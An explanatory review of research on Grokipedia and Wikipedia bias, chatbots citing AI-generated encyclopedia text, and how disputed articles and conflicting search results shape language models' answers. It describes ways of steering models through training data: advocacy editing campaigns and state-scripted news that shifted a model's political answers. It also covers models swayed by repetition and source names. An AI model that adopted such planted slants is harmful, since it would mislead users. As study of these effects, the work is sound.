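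The four models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Each model found more bias in Grokipedia, including Grok, though its averages were close (0.42 points from neutral for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia). Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians the further right their parties were on economics, by 0.22 points per standard deviation. It was less favourable to politicians whose parties support equality for LGBT people. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to these politicians and to those from parties open to immigration, and showed no clear preference on economics.

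The percentages depend heavily on which model does the rating. Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Nobody has checked the ratings against human ones. The models may also have learned from Wikipedia what an encyclopedia should sound like. Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions for a sample of 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This shows that the definition wasn't causing the result, but it can't rule out a preference acquired in training.

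### A steeper slope

The newest and most informative comparison, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), uses biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, collected from both encyclopedias in November 2026. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. An article's *lean* is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

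Koch and Posztos then brought in evidence from outside the articles. For 1,022 of the politicians they had an ideology score calculated from votes in Congress, running roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). On Wikipedia, lean rises by 0.210 for each unit of ideology. On Grokipedia it rises by 0.437, about twice as steeply. The difference between a politician's two biographies is, on average,

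Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

For a Republican with a score of 0.5, Grokipedia's biography is about 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's. For a Democrat at −0.5, it is about 0.05 further left. The two encyclopedias match at a score of about −0.3, well inside the Democratic range. These results fit an earlier sample from February, in which 89% of Republican biographies were further right in Grokipedia and Democratic ones hardly differed on average.

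Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, but in their equation a politician exactly in the middle, with a score of zero, still moves 0.067 to the right. They found no sign that Musk's donations affected the shifts. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent money shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races where it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

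The program's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. "She has voted against every gun-control bill since 2011" would be neutral, yet the program might well classify its author as conservative. An encyclopedia that gave more space to voting records could therefore get a steeper slope without taking sides. Koch and Posztos think Wikipedia's own slope reflects the program's response to positions that articles merely describe.

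They also give an example that looks more like endorsement. In 2019 Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law banning abortion once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat. Wikipedia reports this, whereas Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program put the chance of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's version and almost one for Grokipedia's. "Pro-life" is the anti-abortion movement's own name for its position, so using it without comment suggests sympathy, but the phrase also conveys a fact about DeWine. People would have to read and label the sentences one by one to find out how much of the steeper slope is endorsement.

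### When one model's text becomes another's source

In January 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists some of the subjects, including the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from Grokipedia was also appearing in Claude's answers. Journalists chose the questions, so the tests can't show how often chatbots cite Grokipedia in ordinary use.

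In a broader count that DiResta and Robertson cite, the marketing software company Ahrefs had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems by March 2026, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. Grokipedia's citations still matter on obscure subjects, where there may be few other pages for a search to return.

Some of Grokipedia's sources are chatbot answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok that users of Musk's social network X had shared. One user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article then cited the conversation, near the start, for the claim that a food contamination scandal had affected trust in Belgian institutions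 during his term.

Another company's assistant might then find the article and repeat the claim, a journalist might copy it from the assistant, and a developer might train the next model on the journalist's story. A reader would find the same claim in a chatbot's answer, an encyclopedia and a newspaper, although the only evidence for it was one answer to a request for damaging information. Nobody has traced the Verhofstadt claim through all these steps, but each could easily happen. The warning that some of the material was speculative had already disappeared at the first step.

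In March 2026, Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to write articles. This reduces the risk that a model will retrieve another model's prose from Wikipedia. The ban can't keep out all generated claims, because an editor who writes by hand may still take a fact from a news story whose author relied on a chatbot.

### Whether a second encyclopedia helps

Critics of Wikipedia want an alternative mainly because of its source rules. Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia argues that relying on approved sources can reinforce narratives that "align with institutional biases in academia and media", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Sanger, who wants Wikipedia to drop its source blacklists, welcomed Grokipedia. The critics have a serious argument, because readers with only one encyclopedia may never notice a skew in its list of reliable sources. A second encyclopedia with a different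 list would at least show them that someone had chosen which sources to trust.

A model can also find things that volunteers miss. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) still considers Grokipedia good at finding details from remote parts of the internet. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred its article on the Canadian actress Ellen David because Wikipedia's crammed her films into one long sentence.

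Defenders of Wikipedia's rules reply that an encyclopedia without such rules cites worse sources, and the figures above support this. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, cites InfoWars twice without telling readers that it is a conspiracy website. PolitiFact reviewed some articles and found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked citations or made misleading or opinionated claims.

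The defenders have the better case against Grokipedia, but not against having more than one encyclopedia. Grokipedia is less of an alternative than its size suggests, because much of its text comes from Wikipedia and one company's model generates the rest. Someone who wanted to prove Wikipedia's source list wrong would do better to publish a rival list and defend each entry in public. Triedman and Mantzarlis, Eibl and colleagues, Vlahos and colleagues, and Koch and Posztos measured overlap, sources and slant, but none made the most important comparison, which is to check a large sample of claims to see which encyclopedia is more often right.

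### What a model should infer when they differ

If a Grokipedia article agrees with Wikipedia's, it adds little support, because Grok may have copied Wikipedia. Disagreements between the two show which claims to check more closely. They are no reason to think that the truth lies halfway between the articles, and treating the two as equally credible would often produce false balance.

The right response depends on how the articles differ. If one article leaves out a recent event, as Grokipedia did with SpaceX's shares, the cause is probably its age, and a news report can settle the matter. If only one article makes a claim, the model should open the source behind it. The source for the sentence about Verhofstadt is a shared chat, so the model should look for Belgian reporting or leave the claim out.

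Differences in emphasis are harder to settle. Grokipedia's article on the British politician Keir Starmer gives more prominence than Wikipedia's to criticism of his years as chief prosecutor. Critics did make these criticisms, so a model cannot judge how much space the criticisms deserve by checking the citations. It needs to consult other accounts of his career.

A model that cannot check further should generally rely on Wikipedia for plain facts, because its sources rate better and many people can correct it. This advice is weaker for political wording, where Vlahos and colleagues found some slant in Wikipedia too.

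The two sentences about DeWine show why a model shouldn't pick one encyclopedia and ignore the other. Grokipedia's version has the loaded phrase, but it also explains that doctors can typically detect a heartbeat at around six weeks of pregnancy, which helps readers understand what the law does. A good answer would report the signing, give the six-week figure after checking it, and say that DeWine has long opposed abortion.

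## How disputed articles affect what a model learns in training

Developers usually train a model on Wikipedia along with older copies of its articles from websites that reproduced them, so the model can learn a wording that Wikipedia's editors dropped years earlier.

### Which version a model learns

Wikipedia usually enters *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, as a *dump*, a file of all its articles as they stood on one day. Developers often include the dump more than once because it is higher quality than most web pages. The Pile, a public collection used for several open models, includes a March 2020 dump three times. Developers also add pages from web crawls, mainly Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Many of those pages copied or quoted Wikipedia at various times.

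Suppose editors replaced an article's disputed opening sentence in 2022. A developer who includes a 2023 dump three times in the training data adds three copies of the new sentence. If the web crawl also contains 12 copies of the article from before the change, 12 of the 15 copies in the training data (80%) have the old sentence.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a similar imbalance in real training text. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best. Their measure was *perplexity*:

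perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each token)

A token is a word or a piece of one. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Models trained on the Pile best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia dump. The RedPajama models' training text included a dump from March 2023, but they best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that text were versions from before 2023. FalconRW's training text excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned the articles from copies elsewhere, and it best predicted versions from around January 2020.

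Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Removing duplicates from the Pile made the problem worse, because it took out the deliberate extra copies of the dump, and models trained on the result matched an earlier date. Larger models in the same family matched the same date as smaller ones.

These are averages over thousands of articles, for models released in 2023 or earlier, and a developer who knows about the problem can give the newest dump more weight. A model that predicts an old version well also may not answer from it. But a model's advertised cutoff date is still a poor guide to which side of an edit war it learned from. A model trained on a dump from August 2024, a month after editors renamed the "Gaza genocide" article, could still have learned the old title from older copies of the article.

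A drawback of training on newer copies of Wikipedia is that they contain a little more text that earlier language models helped to write. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that language models had influenced articles in some categories by about 1%.

### What 125 edits did to small models

Someone who wins a dispute on Wikipedia may also influence the models that later learn from the article. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, tested this with the work of Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. The group had made 125 edits to 115 articles. One edit described a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint that progress was slow. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the researchers disclose their ties to animal-welfare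 organisations.

They began with *gradient-based attribution*. A gradient is the set of small parameter changes that would make a model better at predicting a given text. If a document and a question have similar gradients, training on the document should help the model with the question. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the researchers compared the gradients of 36 sections the group had edited, and 36 other sections from the same articles, with those of test questions. Across 80 questions about animal welfare, the edited sections made up 68% of the five best matches, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they made up 52%.

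This shows that the link is specific to the topic, but not that the edits had already changed Llama. The researchers supplied the sections themselves, and the method scores a section whether or not the model saw it in pretraining.

Next they estimated the effect of removing each document from training. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) Llama 3.2, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. A program then worked backwards through the training run to estimate each passage's effect. They did this five times, with the passages in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did, about as many as expected by chance.

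The comparison is a weak test, though, because it sets passages about hens and pigs against passages on any subject. Text on animal welfare by any author would probably have done as well. Brazilek and colleagues say that future work needs such text as a control.

Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the group's passages and another on the random ones, and measured perplexity:

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Other Wikipedia text |
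|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the group's passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's main result is a 32% improvement on animal-welfare text by one fine-tuned copy over the other. The improvement over the original model is 29%. The researchers describe this text in the abstract as held out from training, but they report in the methods that they tested each copy on the same two sets of passages they used for fine-tuning. If so, part of the improvement comes from memorizing those passages.

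### From small models to the largest ones

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped how the largest models treat animal welfare. They did not measure this. They start from the assumption that a document's influence shrinks as the training text grows, and correct for the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia:

influence ∝ (w × e) / N

Here w is the weight, e is the number of passes through the text and N is the total number of tokens. They assume 15 trillion tokens, a weight of 3 and three passes for a large model, and 1 trillion tokens with no extra weight for a small one. The large model then dilutes each edit 15 / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7 times as much as the small model, instead of 15 times as much. After allowing for other factors, they settle on two to five times.

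The calculation gives Wikipedia extra weight in the large model's training but not in the small model's, although the researchers write that every known collection gives it extra weight. If both models had the same weight and number of passes, the correction would cancel and the dilution would again be 15.

A more serious problem is that the calculation compares two pretraining runs, whereas the measured effects came from fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of them the group's. Suppose the 125 edits average 200 tokens and a large model trains on each one nine times. They then account for 225,000 of 15 trillion tokens, or about one in 67 million, and a factor of two to five is too small to make up the difference. Fine-tuning also comes after pretraining and changes the parameters differently, so nobody can convert a share of the fine-tuning data into an equivalent share of the pretraining data.

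The researchers also point out that news reports and press releases repeat much of the information in the edits. This makes a large model more likely to have learned about the caged hens, but less likely to have learned about them from the edits.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested dilution directly in pretraining. They trained pairs of models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with each pair's training data differing only in some inserted passages. The models memorised the same passage less well in the larger collection, and could forget passages that appeared early and were not repeated. Larger models memorised more, which gives Brazilek and colleagues some support. Memorising a passage is different from adopting its slant, but the results suggest that an edit matters most on an obscure subject that few other pages cover.

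### A better prediction and a changed opinion

A model can get better at predicting sentences about battery cages without becoming any more opposed to the cages. Brazilek ran into this problem in a later study with Dunn, *Assert, don't describe* (2026). They first used perplexity to compare styles of writing about animals, and two styles seemed to have strong effects. The differences almost disappeared when they rewrote the passages so that both versions had nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary, because the model had been learning the words rather than a point of view.

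They therefore built a new test of 50 questions, each with two possible endings that use almost the same words. One ending favors the animals, and the other acknowledges their welfare but reaches a different conclusion. The score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal ending minus that of the other. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B gave the pro-animal ending the higher average on 48 of the 50 questions.

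The researchers then fine-tuned each model on sets of 100 short passages, with or without one feature of style. Moral words such as "cruelty" raised Llama's score by 0.174 compared with neutral wording, but Mistral's by only 0.073. Claims made with certainty raised Llama's score by 0.192. They raised Mistral's by 0.013, which could be due to chance. Hedged language lowered Llama's score by 0.142 and Mistral's by 0.095. The five largest effects were all smaller in Mistral, the larger model, though not every effect was. Brazilek and Dunn leave open whether any of these effects would appear in pretraining.

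Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck advise advocates to assert a position. Wikipedia's neutrality rule forbids this, so an edit that follows the rule may be poorly suited to passing on an opinion to a model. The edit can still teach the model facts and make it more likely to mention caged hens when a user asks about a restaurant. That would be an influence, but Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck did not test what a chatbot says in conversation.

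Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that training text can change a model's answers in *State media control influences large language models*. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They then gave it standard further training in English and asked it political questions in Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

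State-coordinated news can add far more text to training data than a small editing campaign. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training collection to state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most copies of old Wikipedia articles are likewise found outside Wikipedia.

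### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

When the training text contains both sides' wording, a model may store contradictory answers. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of knowledge conflict using questions about three kinds of fact. Static facts had never changed in Wikidata, the database run alongside Wikipedia, while temporal facts had changed more than once. For disputed facts, the researchers searched the articles in Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for edits that someone had exactly undone, and kept pairs of versions that differed in a single answer. They removed likely vandalism and near-synonyms, and used a language model to write a question for each pair. This left 694 disputed questions. The people who checked them agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

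To measure conflict within stored knowledge, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated *semantic entropy*:

SE ≈ −(1/V) × Σ log p(g)

V is the number of groups, and p(g) is the probability that the model gave to the answers in group g. If all the probability falls on one meaning, SE is 0. If it splits evenly between two, SE is 0.69. (The study's own averages run from about 10 to 19, because any exact wording of an answer is improbable.)

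The researchers then supplied a passage containing an answer and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. For static and temporal facts, they used both the real passage and a copy with a wrong answer substituted. They counted a model as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after reading the passage:

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 persuaded | Mistral persuaded | Qwen2 persuaded |
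|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputed | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the facts most in need of updating are the hardest to correct with retrieved text. The table supports this well for facts that change over time, but the gap is smaller for disputed facts, and in Qwen2 it is only two points.

The explanation that conflict in stored knowledge makes models resist correction is less well supported than the result itself. If it is right, semantic entropy should be higher for disputed facts and should predict resistance. Semantic entropy was highest for disputed facts in Llama 2 and Mistral, but not in Qwen2. On temporal questions, Llama 2's semantic entropy had almost no correlation with how far a passage shifted its answer (0.003), while the number of edits to the fact had a modest negative correlation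 (−0.27). The static questions were also mostly obscure. Llama 2 answered only 13% of them correctly without a passage, so when it adopted a passage's answer, it often had no answer of its own to replace.

Models should not always be persuaded by what they read, either. A model that adopts the position of the last passage it reads would do well on the disputed questions, but a good answer would name both sides.

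Newer work has mostly extended the study rather than repeated it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two contradictory biographies, which might, for instance, name different universities. The researchers read off each model's most likely next word at every layer and found that the models settled towards one answer, then became uncertain only in the last few layers. In GPT-2 XL, the uncertainty began around layer 40 of 48.

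The researchers then tried to change the answer by copying in one layer's activity from a model that had seen only one biography per person. With the best layer, this worked in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. It worked in only 14% to 43% of cases on real facts from DynamicQA. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the many uncontrolled mentions of real facts in the original training text. They found no single mechanism for resolving conflicts, and suggest that the answer depends on which stored version the prompt activates more strongly. If so, a user's wording could determine which side of an edit war the model repeats.

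None of this shows whether the largest models resist correction in the same way. Marjanović and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters and expected the effect to be weaker in larger ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the write-up of a keynote lecture, restates the original finding. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) covers only conflicts between stored knowledge and supplied text about facts with one stable answer.

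### What later training can correct

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. They can use this stage to teach it to attribute disputed claims, avoid loaded words and present both sides. They can also weaken a slant unintentionally. Brazilek and Dunn report that, in separate work by Brazilek and Juliana Seawell, training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had learned in earlier training.

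In the experiment with Chinese state news, however, the slant survived standard later training. This may be partly because that training was in English and the questions were in Chinese. The training also did not aim to remove the slant, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a determined developer could remove it. A developer who checks a model's balance only in English could easily miss the slant.

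Later training is least useful against omissions. A model can learn to say who wrote a study, but it cannot say that Monsanto's employees drafted the glyphosate review unless it has read that somewhere. Developers also have to notice a slant before they can train against it. They are more likely to notice one in an article about abortion than in one about a regional supermarket, where a few edits may be most of what the model has read about the company.

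### An experiment that would measure the effect

A developer could settle the size of the effect by randomising the wording of disputed articles before pretraining a full-size model. Wikipedia's edit histories offer thousands of passages for which editors fought over two versions, A and B. For each passage, the developer would choose one version by lot and put it in the dump. After training, people who did not know which version the model had seen would judge its answers to ordinary questions, with search turned off. The effect is

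P(answer follows A | trained on A) − P(answer follows A | trained on B)

Waight and colleagues write that training many large models on different mixes of text is prohibitively expensive. But this experiment picks the version of each passage at random, so one model is enough, and it could be one the developer was going to train anyway. The experiment needs many passages. With 125 passages and one yes-or-no judgement on each, the standard error is √(0.25/62 + 0.25/63) ≈ 9 percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable. With 5,000 passages, it falls to 1.4 points.

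The developer should also vary how often each passage appears, as Wei and colleagues did with 0 to 256 copies, and control for the old versions on other websites. *How to inject knowledge efficiently* (2025) describes a way to do this for simple facts by deleting every paragraph that contains all the words of a test fact, then inserting the fact a known number of times. Doing this for half of the disputed passages would separate the influence of Wikipedia's wording from that of its copies.

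Asking the same questions before and after the later stages of training would show how much of any slant survives. If the difference between A and B were close to zero at the weight developers normally give Wikipedia, editing campaigns would mainly affect human readers and assistants that search the web.

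## How a model chooses between conflicting search results

An assistant that searches the web often finds pages that contradict each other. Its answer then depends on how the user worded the question, which pages the search engine ranked highest, which extract of each page the system gave the model, and how the model chose among the extracts.

### From the question to the extracts

"Is glyphosate safe?" and "Does glyphosate cause cancer?" ask for much the same information, but a model may answer them differently. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how readily models change their positions, warns that phrasing has a major influence on the opinions they express. Wording may have less effect on the search results. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is harmful",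 and searched Google for both. The two searches returned many of the same pages.

A question can also leave out something the answer depends on. Some pages say coral snakes live in Africa and others say they live in the southern United States, because the name covers both Old World and New World species. These pages don't contradict each other, so a model that chooses between them has misinterpreted the question.

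The search engine's ranking determines which pages the model receives and in what order. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document on each side of a question and swapped their order. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. A search engine that slightly favours one side can therefore influence the answer even if both sides appear in the results.

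Many web pages are too long to use whole, so the system usually extracts a part. Wan and colleagues cut each page into overlapping 512-token stretches and kept the one whose meaning was closest to the question. They left out the web address, the publication date and the headings. Without dates, two extracts can seem to conflict even though each was true when it was written. One of their extracts describes the Florida panther's decline and another its recovery.

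The passage that best matches a question may also be the wrong part of the page. An article that debunks a claim must first state it, and that statement may match the question better than the rebuttal does. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) suggests this, without testing it, as one reason for errors three chatbots made in October 2023 when asked about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. For one of them, Perplexity, fewer than 1% of references were to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin, yet 36% of answers departed at least partly from what experts considered accurate.

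### What makes an extract persuasive

Wan and colleagues ran the first detailed test of how a model chooses between conflicting extracts. They gave the model one extract that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and told it to answer using only those texts. An extract's *win rate* was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that extract's answer. The researchers then edited the extracts to see what changed the win rate.

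Adding scientific references to an extract or making its tone more neutral had no effect on its win rate or lowered it slightly, although people often look for these features when they judge a website. Starting the extract with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially. The models of the time, which included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2, seemed to respond much more to how relevant a text looked than to how well it supported its claims.

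A later paper, *MillStone*, objects that Wan and colleagues' questions may themselves push a model towards one answer. It also cites research by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding statistics and quotations to a page made it much more prominent in AI-powered search. A page's style may therefore affect whether a search system features it, even if references do little to make a model choose one extract over another.

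Naphade studied groups of documents instead of pairs, collecting 15,058 documents on 1,635 controversial questions. On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed the model's original answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. Distinct documents changed 63% to 68% of answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases changed 70% to 77%. In Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

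A language model wrote the paraphrases, and earlier research found that models favour text generated by other models, so style may explain part of the difference. Repetition also had less influence when the model began with one document on each side. Different documents then had more effect on the largest model than paraphrases did, though this was not always true of the smaller ones. Naphade therefore recommends that search systems look for dissenting pages, remove duplicates and shuffle the results.

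Asking a model which documents influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, random guesses would have been right about 11% of the time.

### Thirteen models and four kinds of source

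Wan and colleagues had removed the web addresses, so their test could not show whether a claim's publisher affects a model's choice. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of the source by inventing both the facts and the sources, so the models had no stored knowledge of the facts and none of the sources had a reputation.

The researchers took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one value at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location. This gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that were equally plausible but contradicted each other. They attributed the tables to newspapers, government bodies, named individuals or social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. Then they asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which of the two values was correct.

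For each pair, they calculated a *source preference*:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives value A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when a civil registry supplies A and a social media account supplies B. SP is then 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the 55% removes the model's tendency to choose A regardless of source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because an answer's position tends to affect whether models choose it.

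All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven of them preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (people and social media accounts), and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, though popularity is a weak reason to believe a claim about someone's date of birth. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

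The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the right choice when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source, but nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less.

The preference for government sources is easier to defend here than in a political dispute. The government bodies matched their subjects, so a civil registry supplied facts about people, and a registry should have accurate birth dates. A government's account of its own conduct in a war is different, as many editors of the "Gaza genocide" article argued, and a model that ranks governments first would treat the two alike.

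### Repetition and how to reduce its effect

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media, the strongest type of source against one of the weakest, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift towards it | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
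| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second account supporting the claim moved the models by about 6 points, while a second copy from the same account moved them by 30. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it.

If a search returns three copies of a disputed sentence and one independent page that contradicts it, a model may well choose the copied claim. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that searches the web, where Grokipedia and many other sites copy Wikipedia.

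The researchers first tried an instruction that told models to assess the sources and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". It helped, but in most cases too little to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond to repeated claims as it had responded to the same claims without repetition. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(original, new) + 0.8 × D(original, new with repetition)

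D measures the difference between two models' answer probabilities. "Original" is the untrained model's answer when nothing is repeated. The first term keeps the new model close to that answer on ordinary prompts, and the second keeps it close when a table appears twice.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media, which it had not seen in training. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When a claim without a source appeared twice and conflicted with a claim from a government source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

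These improvements are large, but they were measured on one small model choosing between two tables, and they combine the effects of the training and the instruction. The method also increased the preference for government sources over social media from 3.4 points to 9.1. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether it would work on ordinary web pages. Simply deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, but on the web, two similar reports may come from journalists who each checked the facts, and deleting one would lose evidence.

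### Real outlets and websites

The newspapers in the experiment are invented, so they have no politics, no record of errors and no readers who love or hate them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would favour the New York Times over Fox News, or whether such a preference would reflect accuracy or politics. It also can't show how models treat a source with expertise on one subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, the opposite of what the ranking of newspapers over individuals would have predicted.

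*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from the left, centre and right about the same event. Each model chose one article per event, and most models favoured outlets on the left and in the centre. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably, and models often chose right-leaning stories that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models had weaker preferences.

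The swaps show that the outlet's name affects the choice regardless of the article's content, but not that the preference is political. AllSides rates outlets by their political leaning, and the study did not measure their accuracy, so a model that had learned which outlets make fewer errors could produce the same pattern if those outlets leaned left. Even then, the model would be judging an article by its publisher's reputation. An instruction not to favour any source barely reduced the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

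Some chatbots also favor certain outlets when choosing what to cite. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to draw on. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News or the New York Post. Gemini's preference was less clear because almost all its citations were to sources outside the list.

The newest study, *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met. The study then compared pairs of results in which one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other and the searching model chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a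 site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and subjects.

Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on a result made models choose it more often. Supplying missing details about an item also weakened the preference, as did a prompt that countered assumptions about particular sites. This is more encouraging than Khan and colleagues' result with a general instruction. However, Song and colleagues did not test news or encyclopedias, and it is much easier to supply a missing hotel price than to judge whether a political article is fair.

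### Contradictory medical documents

None of these experiments shows how often a model ends up with the right answer. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured this with 81 yes-or-no health questions that had answers supported by scientific evidence. They assembled 920 pairs of real documents, one giving the correct answer and the other the wrong one, and tested models with neither, either or both:

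| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

A model that always answered "no" would have been right in 73.5% of cases. Llama scored lower than that when given both documents, and even when given only the correct one. Meditron3, a version of Llama with further medical training, made much better use of correct documents and was misled by incorrect ones less often.

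GPT-4o was the best at using the documents, but its accuracy fell by 13 points when the incorrect document came first. This drop is much larger than the order effect Naphade found, though Meditron3 showed almost no order effect. The search engine's ranking can therefore determine whether a model like GPT-4o answers correctly.

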